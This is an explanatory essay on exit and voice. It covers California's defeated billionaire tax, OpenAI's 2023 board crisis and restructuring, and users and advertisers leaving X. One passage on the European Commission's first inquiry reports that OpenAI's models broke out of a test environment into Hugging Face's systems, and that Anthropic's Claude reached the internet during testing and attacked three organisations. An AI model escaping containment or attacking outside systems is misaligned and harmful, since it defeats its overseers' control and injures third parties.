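The net loss depends much more on how long the state would go without the leavers' income tax. A net loss of $38.9 billion after collecting $30 billion implies lost income tax worth about $69 billion in today's money. Boll and colleagues calculate that at the Hoover paper's discount rate of 1.5 per cent, losing a dollar every year forever is equivalent to losing $67 today. At that rate, a permanent loss of about $1 billion a year would account for the whole $69 billion. Over five years, the same annual loss would come to less than $5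 billion. This is only a rough check because the Hoover simulations used a range of rates, but it suggests the two sides disagree more about how long the loss would last than about its yearly size.

Boll and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for a one-time tax to cause a permanent loss, because if no second tax followed, people would come back or new fortunes would replace the old ones. David Gamage, a law professor who helped write the measure, went further and called the Hoover work "bad faith analysis" in CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*. Jaros replied that departures depend on whether billionaires believe the state will tax them again, whatever the law says.

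Some history supports Jaros. California temporarily raised its top income tax rates in 2012 and later extended the increase to 2030. Voters then made the higher rates permanent by passing Proposition 3 on the same day they rejected the billionaire tax. But if an estimate counts billionaires who would leave because they expect more wealth taxes, it should also count what those later taxes would raise from the people who stay.

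An estimate from the tax's opponents seems too high. CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026) forecast annual revenue losses of $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion, including knock-on effects on the economy. Boll and colleagues calculate that this is more than all the state's billionaires pay in income tax. They say Jared Walczak, who wrote the forecast, assumed that founders' taxable income rises in line with their wealth. But Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google fortunes in 2019, 2020 and 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay.

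### What Scandinavian wealth taxes can show

The best evidence on how many rich people leave because of a wealth tax comes from abroad. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025; published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2026) uses tax records from Sweden and Denmark. Sweden abolished its wealth tax unexpectedly, so the study compares households that had been paying it with slightly less wealthy ones that had not. After the repeal, wealthy people became about 30 per cent less likely to leave, but so few had been leaving each year that the effect on their total number was small. In the long run, an extra percentage point of annual wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. Two Danish reforms gave similar results.

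The study also found that when an entrepreneur emigrated, his firms employed 33 per cent fewer people and paid 51 per cent less tax, mostly because some firms closed. But other Swedish companies absorbed 45 per cent of the closed firms, and few workers suffered lasting losses. The emigration caused by an extra percentage point of tax therefore reduced national employment by only 0.02 per cent. For every extra dollar the tax raised, the government lost 22 cents because people moved and 54 cents because people who stayed saved less, avoided tax or evaded it.

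California differs from Sweden in several ways that make these figures less reassuring for supporters of wealth taxes. A Swede who wanted to escape the tax had to leave the country, and could remain taxable for five years after moving if he kept strong economic ties there. A Californian can move to Nevada without changing his citizenship or language, and still live a short flight from the office. Sweden also exempted stakes of more than a quarter in private businesses, so many founders had little reason to leave, whereas Proposition 40 would have taxed those stakes.

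Moving within a country seems easier. Boll and colleagues draw on research from Spain and Switzerland, where regions set their own wealth taxes, and assume that an extra percentage point of annual tax drives away about 10 per cent of the taxable wealth. On that assumption, California would still net about 88 cents of each dollar that a 1 per cent annual tax would raise if nobody moved. Of the 12 cents lost, ten are wealth tax from the people who leave and two are their income tax.

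Rich Americans do not move between states very often. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) cites research that found 2.4 per cent of millionaires change states in a year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population, because businesses, families and friends keep them where they are. But that can change quickly. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found that after Norway raised its wealth tax, the share of affected households leaving rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 2 per cent in a year.

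All these studies describe the average behaviour of thousands of wealthy households, but in California, revenue depended heavily on four people. An estimate that one wealthy household in fifty will probably leave cannot be used to predict whether Larry Page's household will be the one to go.

### Why Brin both moved and campaigned

Brin would not have needed the campaign if leaving had freed him completely from the tax. Fortune put his potential tax bill at about $13 billion, so the expected tax savings would cover his $102 million in spending if it lowered the measure's chance of passing by about 0.8 percentage points.

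His move changes this calculation only if the tax authorities would have accepted it. If there was an even chance that they would, his expected bill falls to $6.5 billion, and the campaign has to lower the chance of passage by about 1.6 points to justify its cost. If he was 90 per cent sure of having escaped the tax, the campaign has to lower it by nearly 8 points. Since he was probably still a resident in January, the original calculation, which ignored the move, is likely to be closest. The house at Lake Tahoe was more useful against later taxes, or if a court moved the residence date. Proposition 42 offered him similar protection from later wealth taxes without requiring him to leave.

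The same arithmetic explains why Brin paid for so much of the campaign. A resident worth $1.1 billion faced a tax of $55 million, so he would have lost money by spending $102 million even if it had guaranteed victory, and he could leave the expense to Brin. This free-rider problem was much worse for supporters. A tax that raised $100 billion would be worth about $2,500 to each of California's 39 million people, so a supporter who gave $100 would have needed to raise the tax's chance of passing by 4 percentage points to come out ahead, which no ordinary donation can do. The union solved part of the problem by acting for its members, but it was still outspent eleven to one.

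Hirschman thought that people who leave generally give up their standing to complain. A founder who moves from California to Nevada loses his California vote, but he can still finance campaigns in California, so a very rich person need not lose his voice by leaving.

### Fear of departures or the power of money

Voters may have rejected the tax because they believed the billionaires would leave. In the official guide, opponents cited a forecast that departures would cost the state $25 billion, and Page's and Brin's moves made that warning easier to believe. Croucher favours this explanation, noting that voters made the higher income tax rates permanent on the same day. He concludes that they were willing to tax the rich but not to risk the very richest leaving.

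The local results do not fit this pattern neatly. In early counts, 55 per cent of voters in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, opposed the tax. But 55 per cent supported it in San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had as much to lose from an exodus, according to Ma (2026), in *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax*. The comparison with income tax is also imperfect, because Proposition 3 kept existing rates and did not face a $378 million campaign.

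Opponents also made an argument unrelated to exit, warning that lawmakers could extend the tax to ordinary people's savings, homes and retirement accounts. The measure's text gave this warning little support. It authorised a one-time tax on billionaires, and lawmakers could amend it only to further that purpose, by a two-thirds vote of each house. In the AP Voter Poll, about seven in ten voters aged 65 or over opposed the measure. The warning about retirement savings may have influenced them, though they may have had other reasons.

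Supporters of the tax blamed its defeat on the opposition's spending. "Buying an election is not the same as winning the debate," they said, and promised to return in 2028 if the state did not protect patients' health care. The opposing coalition said voters had rejected a "reckless experiment" on the economy. Musk's spending had failed in Wisconsin, but the margin in California was so small that either the threat of exit or the opposition's spending could have decided the vote.

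Exit and voice also worked together. Brin paid to spread the warning that people like him would leave. Politicians and established organisations had heard this warning before most of the advertising reached them. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax because he thought it would push rich residents out, and in June he failed to reach a deal with the union in time for it to withdraw the measure, as TIME (2026) reported. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and the California Medical Association worried that the state budget would suffer if many wealthy taxpayers left. Their opposition let the campaign against the tax present itself as a defence of public services, which billionaires could not easily have done alone.

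### A national tax

As an alternative, Newsom called in June for a national minimum tax that would make billionaires pay at least the rate their own workers pay. Billionaires could not avoid it by moving from California to Nevada, and moving abroad would help very little, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Those who give up citizenship must pay tax on their unsold gains, currently at 23.8 per cent. For a founder whose fortune is almost entirely unsold shares, this tax would cost more than four times as much as Proposition 40.

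How much a national tax raised would depend on what counted as income. Page and Brin have had years with almost no taxable income from their largest asset, so a minimum rate on ordinary income would raise little from it. President Biden proposed a 25 per cent minimum tax that counted gains on unsold assets as income. Boll and colleagues estimate that it would have been at least four times as heavy as the California tax.

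Congress did not pass Biden's proposal, and billionaires can campaign against a national tax as they did against a state one. Supporters of Proposition 40 also had reason to doubt Newsom's alternative, because he had endorsed Proposition 42. If Congress does nothing, state lawmakers now need voter approval to pass a new tax on those assets.

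## OpenAI and threats to leave

Brin could take only his own fortune out of California, but a company can threaten to take thousands of jobs. Its employees can also threaten to leave the company. In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, said it might stop operating in the European Union. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed him, then took him back after nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. In 2025, OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving California.

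### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit business to attract investors but left the non-profit's board in control. The independent directors held no shares in the business, so they could in principle put the mission ahead of profit.

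On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

Fuller reasons came out later, many of them in a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior managers had complained about him (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Altman described the launch as a preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Mira Murati, the board's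 choice for interim chief executive, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's claims, but the jury did not decide whether the board had been right about Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the next board, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety. It also found that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. Still, part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, so a board that cannot believe what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety.

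### The offer that made the threat credible

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces, called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complained that they had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories wanted every director to resign and Altman to return. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

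Such a threat would ordinarily be hard to believe, because employees who quit would lose shares they had not yet earned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, removed most of that cost. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and his colleagues would join Microsoft (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). According to the staff letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI.

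According to GeekWire, Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire the team and match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though the actual amounts would have varied enormously. California law also voids most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. In the game by Clark and colleagues, leaving had become better for the employees than staying on the board's terms.

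The offer also helped the staff act together. A researcher who quits alone loses her colleagues and the computers she needs, but if everyone moves, she keeps both. Once hundreds of people had signed, adding another name carried little risk.

Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could gain by refusing. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI's work might have slowed, and a director worried about AI could have accepted that. But if they all went to Microsoft, they would continue the same work beyond the non-profit's control, and the directors would be left in charge of an almost empty company. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the staff's threats much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

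On 21 November the board gave in and Altman returned. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Nadella and his colleagues vetted candidates by text message. Nadella's reply to one name was "No". The new chairman, Bret Taylor, later testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. In their letter, staff said they "may choose to resign" before saying they would do so "imminently", and Nadella testified that hiring them was not what he preferred. Not all 747 signers necessarily admired Altman. According to Quartz, Toner later said that employees expected to make a lot of money from a coming share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that many feared retaliation if they opposed him. She also thought they might have heard that the only alternative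 to Altman was the company's destruction, according to Entrepreneur. Toner had lost the dispute and had reason to discount the support for Altman, but the share sale was real and gave staff a strong financial reason to want the company intact.

The staff also had a fair complaint that the board had not explained the dismissal clearly. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, said he could not get a clear explanation from the directors either and called the affair "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but had not convinced anyone it depended on that the dismissal was justified.

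### A remark about leaving Europe

Six months earlier, Altman himself had said OpenAI might leave the EU, where lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, a law that sets safety and transparency rules for AI. At an event in London on 24 May 2023, he said of the rules, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." Perrigo (2023) reported the remark in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* reports that he then said OpenAI would try, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible".

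Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let American companies blackmail them. Within days Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, DW reported.

The Decoder (2023) argued that Sam Altman had only stated the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a law has to stop operating. That is a fair reading of his words in London. But he also told Reuters that the draft EU AI Act would overregulate and that he had heard lawmakers would pull it back, so they understandably took the remark as pressure. The threat was weak because leaving would have handed Google a market that The Decoder put at more than 500 million customers, though the EU's population is closer to 450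 million.

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Unlike a founder who moves to Nevada to avoid tax, OpenAI could not escape the Act just by moving an office from Dublin to London. It would also have to stop serving European customers.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the largest fine would equal 15 per cent of one year's European sales. That could wipe out a year's profit there, but leaving would give up all future sales there. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, so it can now force OpenAI to leave the EU, a step Altman once mentioned as something OpenAI might choose.

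### The Commission's first inquiry

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were the first companies to test these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

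*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Neither company appears to have responded by threatening to leave.

They may have a better defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers therefore doubt the Act applies. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid some of the Act's rules and keep its European customers by reserving its most powerful models for its own use, though this would not have given Hugging Face any more protection.

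### California and the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. The original version would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general could object because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's could because OpenAI does business and holds charitable assets there. Delaware's attorney general also represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Nobody had represented these beneficiaries when the board and staff bargained over Altman.

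Nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 signatories of an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. OpenAI soon agreed to keep the non-profit in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, credited this change to pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI continued to defend the rest of the plan, and maintained in a letter to Bonta that it was fully complying with the law (OpenAI, 2025).

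In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if regulators blocked the plan. They feared losing about $19 billion of investment that depended on the plan, according to Outlook Business. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes the company's response that it had "no plans to leave", the same phrase Altman had used about Europe.

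Moving would probably have done little to solve the legal problem. California supervises out-of-state non-profits that do business or hold assets there, and Delaware would still have had to approve the plan. OpenAI also needed its researchers to move with it. The people who had threatened to leave for Microsoft could also have refused to move to Texas, and nearby rivals would gladly have hired them. Data centres are even harder to move than researchers, but they gave OpenAI less reason to stay in California because it was already building its largest ones in other states.

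California had something to lose, and OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as central to the state's economy. San Francisco's mayor phoned Bonta to stress that the company was still in the city. Then Altman told Bonta that he would neither leave nor sue even if Bonta blocked the plan, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report. Bonta had been ready to sue but reached an agreement instead.

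The California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the non-profit appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board.

OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties and the non-profit board's ability to advance the mission. It could therefore still leave, but it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before moving either headquarters. Critics thought other parts of the deal were also weak, and Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about what would keep the non-profit independent.

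The memorandum mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of benefit to California, which suggests that the company's presence in the state mattered in the bargaining. But the attorneys general got much of what they wanted, including continued control by the non-profit, which OpenAI had first proposed to end.

That control may be weak in practice. The directors in 2023 already had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they had to reverse his dismissal within five days. In May 2026 seven of the non-profit's eight directors also sat on the for-profit board, though the agreement gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only the non-profit. If the safety committee stopped a profitable release, employees with valuable shares could threaten to leave again, and nothing in the agreement would make that threat less credible.

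### Staff who think their own models are unsafe

By November 2026, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

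An employee who resigns stops contributing to work she thinks is dangerous, but she also loses her vote when her colleagues decide whether a model is ready. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI on a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. When OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. In 2026 she told the jury in Musk's case that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. Her testimony reached the public, but by then she had no say in what OpenAI built.

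Moving to a rival may not help much either. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Five years later, Axios found the same fears at both companies. Hirschman illustrated this problem with car buyers who switched from one unsafe make to another.

Contracts can make it expensive for employees to criticise a company after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. At least one, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them, and Altman said it had never taken anyone's earned shares. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and employees who resign still give up shares they have not yet earned. A stock market listing makes leaving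 easier in one respect, because staff can eventually sell the shares they already own.

The law gives more protection to employees who go to the authorities than to those who go to the press. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred large AI developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. Engineers in other departments have less protection under SB 53, and it does not cover people who talk to journalists, which helps explain why most of those who spoke to Axios did so anonymously. Senior people can speak more openly. The head of alignment at Anthropic, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too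 fast for us to keep safe".

Employees who stay and argue keep their pay, shares and access to information, and they can succeed when enough colleagues join in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including directors and vice-presidents, asked Google to reject a deal for classified military work (Fortune, 2026). But most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and in 2024 Google dismissed dozens of people after sit-ins against a contract with Israel.

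Employees who want to stop a release could try to copy the 2023 letter and threaten to resign together, but the threat would be harder to make credible. Microsoft offered to hire everyone at OpenAI because it wanted them to continue the same work, and no AI company has a similar reason to spend $25 billion on people who want that work to stop.

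## Users and advertisers who leave X

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, but users of a social network have no such offer, and each has to decide alone. After Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, he dismissed about half the staff, restored banned accounts, and later renamed the service X. Many users announced they were leaving, and several groups of researchers tracked what they did next.

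### Second accounts on Mastodon

The first destination was Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose users can follow one another. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), an early study of about 136,000 people who made the move, found that only 2.26 per cent had deleted their Twitter accounts. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) checked about 2,000 people who had joined Mastodon and found that 99 per cent tweeted in the 30 days after joining, slightly more than in the 30 days before. Most of these people had opened a Mastodon account while keeping their Twitter account.

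Many people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon did not stay active on it. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) found that 69 per cent of migrants were still active after one month, 55 per cent after three and 45 per cent after six. Mastodon became busier for a time when Twitter suspended Mastodon's own account and several journalists in December 2022. But more people shifted their attention back to Twitter than towards Mastodon, according to *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (2023). Academics who kept posting on Mastodon gained few new followers, which *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) gives as a possible reason why others gave up.

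### Why nobody gains by going first

A social network is worth more to each user when more of her contacts are on it, which economists call a network effect. Suppose 101 users of X are all contacts of one another. Each contact is worth 1 to a user on X and would be worth 1.5 on a better-run rival. If everyone moved, each user would get 150 instead of 100, but a user who moved alone would get 0. She gains by leaving only once more than 40 of her contacts have left, because 40 contacts on the rival are worth the same as the 60 who remain on X. All 101 people may therefore stay on X even if they all prefer the rival.

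The calculation changes if the user keeps both accounts. Suppose her contacts also keep their old accounts, and each one who joins the rival adds 0.5 to the value of her second account. If the time and trouble of having that account amount to 5, it is worthwhile once more than ten contacts have joined. If they amount to only 0.4, one contact is enough.

In this example, a user who deletes her X account saves the effort of running two accounts, which is worth five contacts to her, but loses everyone who is only on X. She therefore benefits from deleting it only when fewer than five such contacts remain. Being able to keep a second account makes it easy to join a rival but gives people little reason to leave X completely.

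### Bluesky and Threads

Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). It had about 40 million registered accounts by late 2025. Threads, which Meta launched in 2023, grew much larger. It let Instagram users sign in with their existing accounts and follow the same people. In August 2025 Meta reported that Threads had more than 400 million monthly users. In January 2026 the analytics company Similarweb estimated that Threads had 141.5 million daily users on phones and X had 125 million, although X still had far more visitors on the web.

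The most detailed evidence on who moved concerns academics. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) matched 276,431 scholars on Twitter against Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18 per cent had joined Bluesky, as had 27 per cent of those who had used Twitter at all that year. By early 2025, 18.6 per cent of those who joined had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who had not joined.

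Multiplying those shares gives a clearer picture of complete exit. Only about 3.3 per cent of the scholars had both joined Bluesky and deleted X, while about 9.4 per cent had deleted X without joining Bluesky. Roughly three in four of those who left X altogether had therefore gone to some other network or to none. (The figures are approximate, since the study counted any account that had become unavailable as deleted and may have missed some people's Bluesky accounts.)

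Heavy users were more likely to join Bluesky than light users, even though they might seem to have the most to lose by moving. Quelle and colleagues think they were keeping their audience on X while building another in case they needed it. People who posted about politics were also more likely to join, and scholars in the arts and humanities joined more than twice as often as those in medicine.

Contacts also influenced one another's decisions to move, though less than the raw figures suggest, because friends tend to be alike and react to the same news. A ban in Brazil made it possible to separate influence from these other causes. A court suspended X there on 30 August 2024, and about 7 per cent of the Brazilian scholars joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37 per cent across the whole network. Scholars abroad who followed several Brazilians then became more likely to join too,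 although the ban did not affect their own access. In a separate comparison of similar users, a contact's move roughly doubled a person's chance of joining the next day, and the effect faded within a week.

Users who quickly found their old contacts on Bluesky tended to stay more active. Following an additional 10 percentage points of available contacts on the first day was associated with 12.6 per cent more active days later. Keen users probably search harder for old contacts and would have stayed longer anyway, so the contacts may account for only part of the difference.

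### What departures changed at X

X went on making unpopular changes while people were leaving. In autumn 2024 it decided to let people see the posts of users who had blocked them, and it rewrote its terms of service. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) cites press reports that Bluesky's user numbers then jumped, but X kept both changes.

X could afford to lose users and advertisers because its owner, Elon Musk, was rich enough to cover the losses, much as the treasury had covered those of Hirschman's Nigerian railways. In 2025 Musk merged X into his AI company, xAI, which SpaceX later bought, so users' departures now matter even less to the overall business. Brazil's ban on X changed the company's conduct more than the gradual loss of individual users did. X had refused to block certain accounts or name a legal representative in Brazil, but it complied after losing the whole country at once, and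 the court restored the service in October 2024.

X cited its own decline to argue against stricter regulation in the EU. The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", platforms so large that businesses depend on them to reach customers, and X was big enough for the law to presume that it was one. *X's online social networking service not designated as gatekeeper* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) recounts how the company argued that its user engagement was low and falling. The European Commission accepted its case in October 2024. People who left may therefore have helped X avoid rules that would have made leaving easier for everyone else.

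Most critics kept at least some of their voice on X. Politically outspoken scholars were the most likely to join Bluesky, but most scholars who joined stayed active on X. Of those who joined, 17.9 per cent had gone quiet on X, compared with 31.4 per cent of those who never joined, probably because the joiners were heavier users to begin with. But these figures don't show what scholars still say on X. A scholar may announce her papers there and argue about X's owner on Bluesky, where X's remaining users won't see it.

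Institutions that leave X can still speak publicly about it. The Guardian stopped posting there in November 2024 and continued to report on it. But X sued one outside critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had documented a rise in hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Michigan Public, 2024). A group with less money for lawyers might have kept quiet.

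### Advertisers in court

Advertisers can leave much more easily than users. A toothpaste maker does not need its rivals to move with it, and it can spend the same budget on Instagram the next day. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, wrote standards on what content brands should avoid appearing beside. By X's account, at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in the last two months of 2022, and dozens more cut back substantially. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

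In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and several advertisers under antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition. The suit eventually named ten advertisers, including Mars, Lego and Shell. The federation closed its Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) within days, according to MediaPost's *Musk Appeals Dismissal Of Ad Boycott Suit Against WFA, Others*, so the suit had an effect long before a judge ruled on it.

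On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle ruled against X, holding that lost revenue did not amount to harm under antitrust law, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reported. X had not alleged that the advertisers were trying to help one of its rivals or to stop other companies from buying its space. "They merely decided that they would not buy from X," she wrote. X appealed, and in its August brief called the affair "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to Ars Technica's *X wants to keep suing advertisers* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

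In Hirschman's account, boycotters use exit to strengthen their voice, whereas a company that quietly stops buying has only exited. This distinction matters in X's lawsuit against advertisers. The advertisers told the court that they had made "individual decisions about their individual advertising plans" (MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*), which describes exit. *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026), a law professor's brief supporting X, compares the case to members of a trade association negotiating jointly for better terms, which is much closer to voice.

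Both descriptions could be partly true. The federation says its members were free to reject GARM's standards, so an advertiser could have left X for its own reasons and still found the shared standards a convenient explanation.

The American administration in which Musk served in 2025 has since restricted organised exit by advertisers. In April 2026 the FTC (the federal competition regulator) and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding on common "brand safety" standards, partly through GARM. The agencies settled, so no court tested the accusation. The FTC announced that, after a similar settlement with Havas, all six of the largest agencies are under orders that restrict such agreements.

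These orders are defensible because competing agencies place advertising for thousands of clients, and if they agreed to avoid a publisher they could ruin it, whatever its politics. Each advertiser may still decide for itself where to advertise. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, which criticises an earlier order, points out that advertisers had always set their own standards in their contracts.

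The legal case is weaker against people who only argue for a boycott. The FTC has also investigated Media Matters, a watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. MediaPost's *Media Matters Fights FTC Over 'Ad Boycott' Investigation* reports that the group calls the investigation retaliation for its journalism and has challenged it in court. In 1982, the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of shops in Mississippi, but the Cato Institute considers it unsettled how far free-speech law limits government action against ideological advertising boycotts.

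### Rules that let users take their contacts along

Legislators have tried to make exit easier for users through data portability and interoperability. Data portability lets a user take a copy of her posts and contacts to another service. Interoperability lets people on different services communicate, as they already can with email. In the earlier example, portability would help the user find the contacts who had moved, and interoperability would let her leave and still communicate with those who had stayed.

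The Digital Markets Act requires data portability and interoperability, but only from gatekeepers and only in part. People in the EU can transfer their posts and likes from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and more than 40 companies have built services that use the new portability tools, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). WhatsApp and Messenger must also be open to rival messaging services. X has neither duty under this law, though the EU's general privacy law entitles its users to a portable copy of data they provided.

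In April 2026 the European Commission decided it was too early to extend the messaging rule to social networks. Its contractor had found limited demand and greater technical difficulties than with messaging, since a network has to handle public posts, comments and feeds as well as messages. The contractor also warned that linking networks might strengthen the biggest firms, according to MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026). EFF's *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) objected that interoperability would let people choose a network with better privacy and stay in touch with friends elsewhere. The limited demand is also weak evidence, because hardly anyone has been able to try linked networks.

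Utah went further with its Digital Choice Act, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to social networks generally, not only gatekeepers. They must give users in the state a portable copy of their data, including their "social graph" of connections, posts and reactions. The Ash Center, a Harvard research centre that supports the law, says existing download tools leave out the social graph. Companies must also build an interface that lets users share their data continuously with other services. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, according to the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), and the state is not known to have imposed one.

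The main privacy objection is that a list of contacts is also information about the contacts. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a Facebook quiz that collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never seen it. Security is a related worry. If users can export all their data at once, so can anyone who steals their passwords, and every service that receives a copy could leak it.

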